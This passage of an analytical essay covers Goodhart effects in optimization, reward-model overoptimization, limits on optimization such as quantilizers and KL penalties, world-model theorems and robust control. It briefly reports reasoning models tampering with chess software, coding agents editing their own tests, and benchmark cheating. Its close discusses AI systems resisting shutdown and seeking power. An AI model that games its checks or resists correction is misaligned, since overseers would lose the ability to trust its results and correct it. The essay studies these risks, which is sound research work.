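where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. They represent optimization as keeping only the fraction $\alpha$ of options with the highest $M$, and they study what happens to $G$ as $\alpha$ shrinks.

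The result depends largely on the *tails* of $G$ and $\xi$, meaning how often they take extreme values. Height has a light tail, since no adult is ten times the average height, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people have many thousands of times the average. An enormous score must come from an enormous goal value, an enormous error, or some of each. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the goal values, an enormous error is by far the most likely explanation, and the score provides almost no information about the goal value.

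The table lists the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out. Normal distributions have very light tails and power laws have heavy ones, with the exponential distribution in between.

| Goal | Error | The average goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average for unselected options |
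| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail, independent | Keeps rising, with proxy and goal almost perfectly correlated |
| Never positive, with no lower limit | Heaviest tail where the goal is worst | Falls without limit |

With a bounded goal and independent errors, even extreme selection does no worse than picking at random. The unlimited harm in the last case arises because the errors depend on the goal. These errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, so an ordinary check of the proxy's accuracy would not reveal the problem. But the worst options have the most extreme errors, so they get the highest scores.

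El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is $\rho$ before selection, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may do harm. The limit is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. For the limit to be the top 1%, the correlation must be 0.99995. The rule doesn't hold for every distribution. In one of their cases, where goal and error both follow power laws, the rule gives a limit of about one option in 256, but the harm appears only at about one in four million.

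The error can also come from a wrong model of the world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimated how much past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the system, estimated and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest estimated satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any setting was 56,539.

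*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the error to depend on the goal and distinguishes four outcomes. There is no Goodhart effect if the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum. The effect is *benign* if the proxy stops being informative but the goal still approaches its maximum, *weak* if the goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum.

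If goal and error are both normal, the average goal among options that score above a high threshold $m$ is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

where $a$ is now the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. When the goal varies more than the error, this fraction is always positive, and the effect is benign. The condition matters. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so the goal falls by one unit for every four that the proxy gains, although both tails are light.

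In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly where the goal is small, so strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Heavier-tailed errors are therefore not always worse, and how the errors depend on the goal can matter as much as how extreme they get.

### Why a learning agent can turn the wrong way

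The argument about tails applies to selecting from a set of options. An agent in training moves gradually from one policy to another, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how it can go wrong along the way. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and its total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and training on a proxy moves the agent through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

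The agent is like a walker in a fenced field whose employer wants her as far north-east as possible but has told her to go as far east as possible. The instruction is only 45 degrees off, and walking east serves both aims until she meets a constraint, a fence that runs south-south-east. By following the fence she still gets further east, but she loses more ground to the north than she gains to the east.

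Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, such as grids with at most 14 squares a side. They made proxies by mixing a random true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. The true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for real systems, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often causes no decline. The effect was milder in agents with shorter planning horizons, which fits the earlier observation that a longer horizon is one way to increase optimization pressure.

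### What experiments on language models have found

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They fit a *reward model* to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The team measured optimization by the *KL divergence* between the trained model and its starting version. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model is to produce them. Writing $d$ for its square root,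 they fitted the change in gold score with two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that value. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, the gain is largest at a quarter of the divergence at which it returns to zero.

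Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. The size of the language model made little difference, though *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the team tried only two sizes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but that each round brings less improvement.

Gao's team found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons between answers and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

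$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

In this reasoning, each answer's quality is a random draw from a normal distribution. Keeping divergence within $K$ limits how strongly the policy can favour good answers, and $M$ comparisons can identify only a limited number of them. Any divergence beyond about $\log M$ is not supported by data and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

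If we ignore constants, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 12.6. Doubling the divergence would take 90 billion comparisons and raise the gain by only about 40%. This helps a developer decide when to stop optimizing. But the gold reward came from another language model, and a theory based on normal distributions leaves out the heavy tails that cause the worst cases.

Models also exploit proxies outside these controlled experiments. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) recounts that when developers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess engine, the models often tampered with the game's software once they inferred that they couldn't win by legal play. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions recent reports of coding agents that edited the tests meant to check their work.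 In June 2026 METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. Such cheating makes a decline harder to notice, because the people looking for one also rely on test scores.

### The case for a limit on optimization

Maier and colleagues generalize from the formal results. They argue that training never produces a model that exactly satisfies its objective, and that the objective never exactly matches what the developers want. Under strong optimization, such a mismatch plausibly causes performance on the true goal to eventually decline. Nobody can tell beforehand when the decline will begin, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. Maier and colleagues also argue that capable agents would resist correction, which raises separate questions about shutdown and control.

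Their claim about training is true but proves little, because a model fails their standard if it falls short of the best possible function by any amount. A thermostat would fail the same standard by being a hundredth of a degree off. They list three sources of error: models that can't represent the best function, limited data, and imperfect optimization. Imperfect optimization can reduce the pressure on a proxy. They point out that developers often cause it deliberately by stopping training early, which is one of the limits they later recommend.

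The mismatch between objectives and intentions is harder to dispute, because nobody has written down everything people want from a general-purpose assistant. Maier and colleagues argue that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function. If they are right, that weakens their next step, where they treat the true goal as a definite quantity whose tail can be compared with the tail of the error.

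The argument depends mostly on the claim that decline is the plausible default. The theorems Maier and colleagues cite don't support their statement that avoiding decline requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. If errors are normal and independent of the goal, the goal keeps rising, though more slowly, even when the errors vary far more than it does. Conversely, light-tailed errors can ruin the goal if they are large and negatively correlated with it. A better reason for concern is that most of the reassuring theorems assume independent errors, while the errors in real reward models probably depend on the quality of the answer.

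Marklund and colleagues offer a different argument for expecting the worst. They consider an agent that knows its environment completely and maximises a proxy defined over outcomes. In their simplest case a fraction $p$ of outcomes is safe, and only one outcome in $L$ turns out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which ones. The proxy therefore has to identify safe outcomes for every eventuality. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability $v$, the proxy must contain at least

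$$L\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants.

Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer would accept a 50% chance of safety. The formula then requires about 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least about 4 million comparisons. That is some 13 times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used, which is a lot but feasible. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

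The bound also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but still assumes that knowing the values in one group reveals nothing about those in another. People who know that a blackout in Lyon is bad can infer that one in Lille is bad too. How much of the result still holds depends on how well a reward model makes such inferences in situations unlike its training data.

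Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can locate the turning point without assuming something about the errors. Aouad and colleagues estimate it from the amount of data, and Karwowski and colleagues from a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can differ. Developers can also use feedback instead of prediction, by having people judge samples during training and stopping when the judgements get worse. This works if the decline is gradual, visible to the judges and reversible. But Maier and colleagues expect a loss of control to be irreversible, in which case developers who wait for a measured decline could stop too late.

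Even so, the argument doesn't show where the limit should be. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. But a safety margin is measured from the breaking point, and they argue that this point is unknown. "Goldilocks' Law", a theorem by Marklund and colleagues, has the same limitation. It shows that, under a mild condition, however little information the designer provides, optimizing some proxy with some positive amount of pressure does better than any policy chosen without information. But it gives no way to find that amount. Restricting capacity could even backfire if developers applied it to the reward model, since Gao's team got better results from larger reward models.

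### Ways of holding back

**Penalties for leaving a base policy.** The usual limit in training is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. In control terms it resembles the weight on effort, which kept the pollution down in the earlier example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the base policy produces outputs with a reward above $t$ with probability $p(t)$. A new policy produces them with probability $1/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, and the divergence is roughly

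$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1/t}{p(t)}.$$

With a light tail such as $p(t)=e^{-t}$, this stays close to 1 however large $t$ is. With a heavy tail such as $p(t)=t^{-3}$, it is about 0.014 at $t=1000$ and keeps shrinking as $t$ grows. The policy can therefore earn a huge reward with almost no penalty by rarely producing a vastly overrated answer. Its other answers are no better than before, so "catastrophic" here means only that the training achieved nothing.

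Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality, provided that true quality has no upper limit. Relaxing the penalty then makes true quality as high as one likes. The scores from two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of the models overrated. Using the best input they found in 1% of cases would have raised the reward by about 0.02, with a divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

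**Quantilizers.** Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in 2016. A *quantilizer* ranks options by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, such as the things a person might do. Because it spreads its choice over a fraction $q$ of the base distribution, no option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. It follows that for any cost that is never negative,

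$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{cost}].$$

If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes one at most one time in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the designers don't know what the disaster is or how the proxy is wrong. It also rules out the policy that gets around the KL penalty in the heavy-tailed example. At $t=1000$, that policy makes the overrated outputs a million times as likely as before, while this quantilizer could make them at most a hundred times as likely.

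The bound limits harm only to the extent that the base distribution is safe. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive actions with $q=0.1$ can make a harmful sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely, unless it chooses among whole plans from the start. Quantilizers also can't find good options that the base distribution almost never produces, which rules out much of what people hope to get from very capable AI. Even a quantilizer that avoids disaster may not be useful. It selects from the top fraction of options, exactly as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's selection of the top fraction $\alpha$, so with heavy-tailed errors, making $q$ too small can eliminate the gains.

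Karwowski and colleagues use their geometric explanation to derive a rule for stopping training early. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which requires knowing how wrong the proxy might be. Training then stops before it could start to reduce any possible true reward within that angle of the proxy. If the limit is correct, the rule provably prevents the true reward from declining, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

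**Set-points.** A scheduler with a set-point of five nurses for new patients would stop adding nurses at five, the best allocation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would not apply, because adding more nurses would no longer improve the score. But the designer has to know that five is the right number, and a target for one variable doesn't protect the others. A controller could still use any amount of an omitted resource to hold the target more exactly, like the imagined AI that built a Dyson sphere to keep checking on a coin. Giving every important variable its own target would help, but the designer would again need a complete list of those variables.

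Language models may fail to keep to a target even when they have one. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested them on simple simulated tasks that required keeping a quantity from getting too high or too low. The models often managed this at first but later began increasing the quantity without limit.

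## Does a capable controller need a model of the world, and what if the model is wrong?

The closed-loop heater handles a cold snap using one measurement and a gain of 0.4, with no description of walls or weather. The optimal heater's rule, $10.5 - 0.45x$, looks just as simple, but whoever derived it had to know how fast the room loses heat. Arguments about powerful optimizers usually assume that the optimizer understands its surroundings well enough to plan. If competence requires an accurate model of the world, this assumption holds for every competent agent, and people might be able to extract that model from the agent. If competence doesn't require one, an agent could do well in familiar conditions and fail unpredictably elsewhere.

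The answer depends largely on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that controllers need models comes from cybernetics. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state $S$ is random with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z = \psi(R,S)$. The regulator can be any rule $p(R \mid S)$, including one that randomizes. It is *optimal* if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

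$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the state, $R = h(S)$. "Simplest" means that it doesn't randomize without need.

For the proof, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks an action leading to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one leading to $z_2$. It could instead always pick the action whose outcome is more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may therefore randomize only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and it can settle on one of them without raising the entropy. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example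 with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them reaches $z_1$ five times in six and $z_3$ otherwise, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it always aims for $z_1$ instead, the entropy falls to zero.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states mapped by $h$. They conclude that engineers have to build models and that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, has to learn by forming them.

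The theorem doesn't support this. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also satisfies $R = h(S)$, and nobody would call it a model. The regulator in the proof also observes $S$ directly, so it never has to infer the state from indirect evidence. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F produces a very predictable outcome. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a forum post, judges the theorem correct but trivial.

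### When memory forces a model

A stronger result needs a reason for the regulator to carry information about the world inside it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, supplies one by splitting the regulator's task in two. It first sees some data $X$ and stores a summary $M$. Later it receives further information $Y$, which can change the problem it faces, and it must act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Wentworth assumes that:

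- the regulator's decisions maximise expected utility;
- it must keep information from the first stage until it acts;
- storage is costly, so $M$ holds as little information as optimal decisions allow;
- $Y$ can pose a wide enough range of problems that, whenever two sets of data justify different beliefs about the system, the best response differs for at least one $Y$.

Under these conditions, $M$ contains exactly the information in the posterior distribution $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the system's states given the data $X$. If $M$ merged two different posteriors, the regulator would choose wrongly for some $Y$. If $M$ separated two sets of data with the same posterior, it would store more information than the regulator needs.

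Suppose a night worker records for ten nights whether a machine jams, then leaves a note for the manager. There are 1,024 possible records. If the manager only has to decide whether to replace the machine, one word is enough. If someone may offer the manager a bet on the next jam at any odds, the note must include the number of jams, which has eleven possible values. The order of the jams doesn't matter, provided that each night is independent and the rate of jamming is constant.

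The conditions also show which regulators don't need a model. A regulator with plenty of memory can keep the whole record, and one with a narrow task can keep just the one-word answer. A regulator that is good but not optimal, like most trained networks, needn't meet the conditions. Wentworth was unsure whether his treatment of imperfect information would also work with Conant and Ashby's entropy measure, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version that does.

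### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact theorem, but the model it requires is of the disturbance. In 1976 Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle* for linear plants. It applies to lasting disturbances that follow a linear law, such as staying constant, rising steadily or oscillating at a fixed frequency. To bring the error to exactly zero despite such a disturbance, and still do so after small changes in the plant, a feedback controller must contain a copy of that law.

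Integral action in the invented room works this way. Let $A$ be extra heating that accumulates according to

$$A' = A + 0.1e,$$

where $e$ is the number of degrees by which the room falls short of 20. The system can settle only when $A$ stops changing, which requires $e = 0$. From then on $A' = A$, the same law that a constant outside temperature follows, and $A$ supplies exactly the extra degree an hour that the cold snap calls for. If the outside temperature instead drops by a degree every hour, the heating has to rise by 0.1 each hour, and $A$ does this only if the room stays a degree too cold. A second accumulator would remove this gap. To cancel a daily cycle, the controller would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours.

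The controller here models the weather and needs no comparable model of the room. The principle doesn't require a model in the simple heater with a gain of 0.4, because that heater tolerates a gap of 2 degrees. An open-loop heater that someone has set perfectly can also do without one, but only until the insulation changes.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

These theorems concern one fixed task or an ideal regulator, but AI developers want agents that can take on new tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one broad class of such agents does need an internal model. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that they need none because the world is its own best model. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with transition probabilities that don't change.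 It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and has at least two actions.

The agent's goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

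$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, a warehouse robot might slip on 30% of its attempts to cross a wet patch. Someone asks it to cross 100 times and to choose, by its first move, between slipping at most $k$ times and slipping more than $k$ times. A competent robot will choose "more" if $k$ is 10 and "at most" if $k$ is 50. It will switch near 30, so an observer can infer the probability of slipping without looking inside the robot.

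With $P = 0.3$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07. If $n$ is 10,001, it is at most 0.02 even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. So even an unreliable agent needs an accurate model to pursue goals over long horizons. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no bound on the error, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

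The argument that general agents must contain a world model doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't reveal anything about any single transition probability. Its choice between two buttons may show which is more likely to open a door, but not how likely either is to open it. The argument also doesn't apply to specialised agents, because they don't accept enough different goals. The proof doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion extends to them.

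Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would describe how the environment really behaves, to within the error bound. It wouldn't show what the agent believes, or whether the agent plans with a model at all. The bound is also weakest, relative to the probability being estimated, for rare accidents, where accuracy matters most for safety. For an accident with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ allows an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could meet the theorem's standard without distinguishing this accident from one that never happens.

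### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that do their jobs with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain how these machines are compatible with a theorem that covers every good regulator. They assume deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and an observer who chooses a *good set* of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the system never leaves once inside.

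For example, suppose a thermostat controls the heater in another invented room, which warms by a degree an hour when the heater is on and cools by a degree an hour when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and the good set is everything from 19 to 21 degrees. Once running, the system cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

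These beliefs also change as they should. If the room is at 19 or 20 and the heater runs for an hour, the room will be at 20 or 21. When a signal from the sensor rules out 20, the heater goes off. The new belief, 20 or 21, is still true but less precise than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

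This theorem applies to every good regulator, but some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model. An observer also can't use the theorem to extract a model from a regulator, because the observer must already know the environment to assign the beliefs. For an unfamiliar AI agent, the method of Richens and colleagues is more informative, but it requires much stronger assumptions.

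### How much error can an optimal controller tolerate?

Having a model doesn't make it accurate. Engineers have studied the consequences most closely for the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, the optimal controller for a linear plant with quadratic costs when sensors measure every state variable. A simple case is a plant with one variable that grows by itself at rate $a > 0$,

$$\dot{x} = ax + u,$$

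where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$. If the cost at each moment is $qx^2 + u^2$, the best rule is $u = -Lx$ with $L = a + \sqrt{a^2+q}$.

Now suppose the actuator is really $m$ times as strong as the model implies. The plant follows $\dot{x} = (a - mL)x$, so it remains stable as long as

$$m > \frac{a}{a+\sqrt{a^2+q}}.$$

The right-hand side is always below one half, so the controller still stabilizes the plant if the actuator is half as strong as expected, or a thousand times as strong. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives this range, from one half to infinity, as the *gain margin* of LQR in general, with the usual cost function. It also gives a *phase margin* of 60 degrees, which means that the response can lag by a sixth of a cycle. These margins are for controllers that act continuously, unlike the hourly thermostat, which had no such protection against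 a high gain.

Sensors rarely measure every variable, so controllers usually estimate the state with a *Kalman filter*, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects the estimate whenever a measurement differs from the prediction. Combining this filter with LQR gives the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* controller, or LQG, which is optimal if the model is right and the noise is Gaussian. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no guaranteed stability margins.

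Doyle's counterexample has two state variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Both variables grow if nothing controls them. The input $u$ acts on $x_2$, the sensor measures only $x_1$, and $w$ and $v$ are noise. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller multiplies its estimate of $x_1+x_2$ by a gain $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$, and the optimal filter multiplies the difference between the measured and predicted values by a gain $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbance $w$.

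If the actuator is $m$ times as strong as the model implies, the filter misjudges the effect of every input. Stability requires, among other things, that

$$1 + (1-m)\,df > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

The modelling error $m - 1$ is multiplied by both gains, so a controller and filter that both react strongly can tolerate very little error.

| $q$ and $\sigma$ | $f$ and $d$ | Excess actuator strength that makes the plant unstable |
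|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.01% |

A second condition limits how weak the actuator can be, and this margin also shrinks towards zero. If sensors measured both variables, the same plant would be stable for every $m$ above $2/f$, which at $q = 1$ means any actuator strength above 47% of the expected value.

Raising $q$, the weight on error, is one way to increase optimization pressure. In this example it makes the controller fragile, even though the cost function is exactly what the designer wants. Doyle noted that engineers often raised this weight, or assumed more noise, to make a design *less* sensitive.

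The result rules out a general guarantee, but many LQG controllers have good margins. In Doyle's plant, unusually, one disturbance affects both variables. If the disturbance entered only through the input, engineers could recover nearly all of LQR's margins by designing the filter for far more disturbance than they expect. Doyle similarly suggested adding fictitious noise, so that the filter is no longer optimal for the model but works better with a plant that differs from it. He concluded that designers otherwise have to test the margins of each design.

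### Planning for the worst plant

Robust control makes the possible errors part of the problem. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plants that might be the real one and chooses the controller $K$ with the best worst case,

$$\min_K \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(K,P),$$

where $J$ is the cost of using $K$ on plant $P$.

In a small invented example, a controller measures an error $e$ and applies a correction of $ge$, but the plant multiplies the correction by an unknown factor $m$. The error at the next step is then $(1-mg)e$. If $m$ is exactly 1, a gain of $g = 1$ removes the error in one step. If $m$ is 3, the same gain doubles the error and reverses its sign at every step. The table gives the gain that minimizes the worst-case error for different ranges of $m$.

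| Possible values of $m$ | Best gain | Error left after each step, worst case | Error left if $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 3 | 0.57 | 71% | 43% |
| 0.1 to 10 | 0.20 | 98% | 80% |
| −1 to 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

With a range of 0.5 to 3, the controller always reduces the error, but if the model was right, it does so much more slowly than it could have. A wider range makes it slower still. In the last row, the correction might push the wrong way, so the controller's best option is to make no correction.

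Robust control is also hard to learn. Tedrake's *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (2024) repeats the joke that it is "encrypted", because its specialists prefer powerful mathematics to simple explanations. *The driver and the engineer*, by Bernat, Chen and colleagues, suggests a division of labour between reinforcement learning and robust control. Reinforcement learning would maximise expected performance, like a racing driver, while robust control would concentrate on model errors and worst cases, like the engineer who helps design the car and diagnose its faults.

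### Can anyone state the set of errors for an AI system?

For an AI agent that works among people, $\mathcal{P}$ has to cover human behaviour, which is already very hard to bound, and also errors in the agent's model, which might have the wrong numbers or lack a variable altogether. If the designers include everything they can't exclude, they end up with the case in the last row of the table.

Data can narrow the set of possible models. Matni's *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?* contrasts machine learning, which uses data to reduce uncertainty, with robust control, which uses feedback to limit the effects of uncertainty. Guarantees from data are probabilistic and generally assume that the system will meet conditions like those in the data. An optimizer can break this assumption by itself, because it tends to pick plans whose value its model overestimates,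 as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues provides a bounded set in principle, since it limits the error in every transition probability. But developers would have to find out how often the agent fails at long sequences of goals in the real environment. They would also need a complete list of the environment's states, which is easy to make for a test with 20 states but not for a company or a city.

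The analogy with Doyle's example has limits too. His filter doesn't adapt when the actuator is stronger than expected, whereas an AI agent might notice and adjust. Learning how a plant behaves while controlling it is a hard problem, and in *Optimal agnostic control of unknown linear dynamics in a bounded parameter range*, Carruth, Eggl and colleagues study a simple version with one unknown parameter that they assume is bounded. Doyle's plant is also unstable without continual correction, but many tasks that people give AI agents can wait while someone checks what has gone wrong.

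Even so, this problem appears with two variables and a perfect cost function, so it would be odd to expect complicated systems to be free of it. Recht argues more generally that engineers shouldn't just hope that a robustness problem found in simple linear systems is absent from nonlinear ones. This is a good reason to distrust a safety proof that assumes an accurate model, but it doesn't show how likely a given AI system is to fail, or how badly.

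### Recht's case against optimization as a foundation

In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), written for his graduate course on feedback and learning, Recht argues more broadly against the idea that optimal control is a universal recipe for decisions that needs only the right cost function and proper Bayesian updating. Engineers usually have to approximate, he argues, so they can't be sure that they are still solving the original problem. When the state is also uncertain, the optimization is at best PSPACE-complete (computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve such problems in general) and at worst undecidable. He concludes that a supposed superintelligent optimizer isn't really solving these problems, and that no one knows what it is actually doing.

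Recht is more sympathetic to the modest claim that optimal control is a convenient way to organise a design. Adjusting a few weights in a cost function is easier than adjusting dozens of separate gains, and nearly optimal LQR solutions usually work well. But LQR loses its margins once the controller has to estimate the state, and robust control has drawbacks too. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht contrasts these methods with simple feedback controllers, which can work on plants that nobody has described precisely. He thinks that robustness ultimately comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

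The argument about complexity proves less than Recht's wording suggests. PSPACE-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a system can be very effective without finding the optimum. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without solving chess. An approximate optimizer could therefore still cause the harms that the informal arguments predict. Recht's argument does undermine the step from a theorem about the optimal policy to a claim about a particular trained system, whether the theorem is alarming or reassuring. Pilot programmes, his preferred remedy, reveal a wrong model only in the situations they include, and engineers can learn from a failure only if it leaves them able to try again.

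## Would an optimal controller resist being corrected?

Engineers can try again after a failure only if they can stop the machine and change it. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave a reason to doubt that people could do this with a very capable AI. They argued that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and gathers resources. Such widely useful means are called *convergent instrumental goals*. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, so an order to fetch coffee gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

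Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats most of these goals as forms of power, since they make an agent better able to get what it aims at. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith answers the objection that humans seek power only because of how they evolved. He argues from the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, not from human nature, that systems that plan in pursuit of bad objectives will have incentives to seek it. Carlsmith allows that training systems not to seek power might be fairly easy for people who try, since human evolution was never aimed at preventing power-seeking.

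### What extra options are worth

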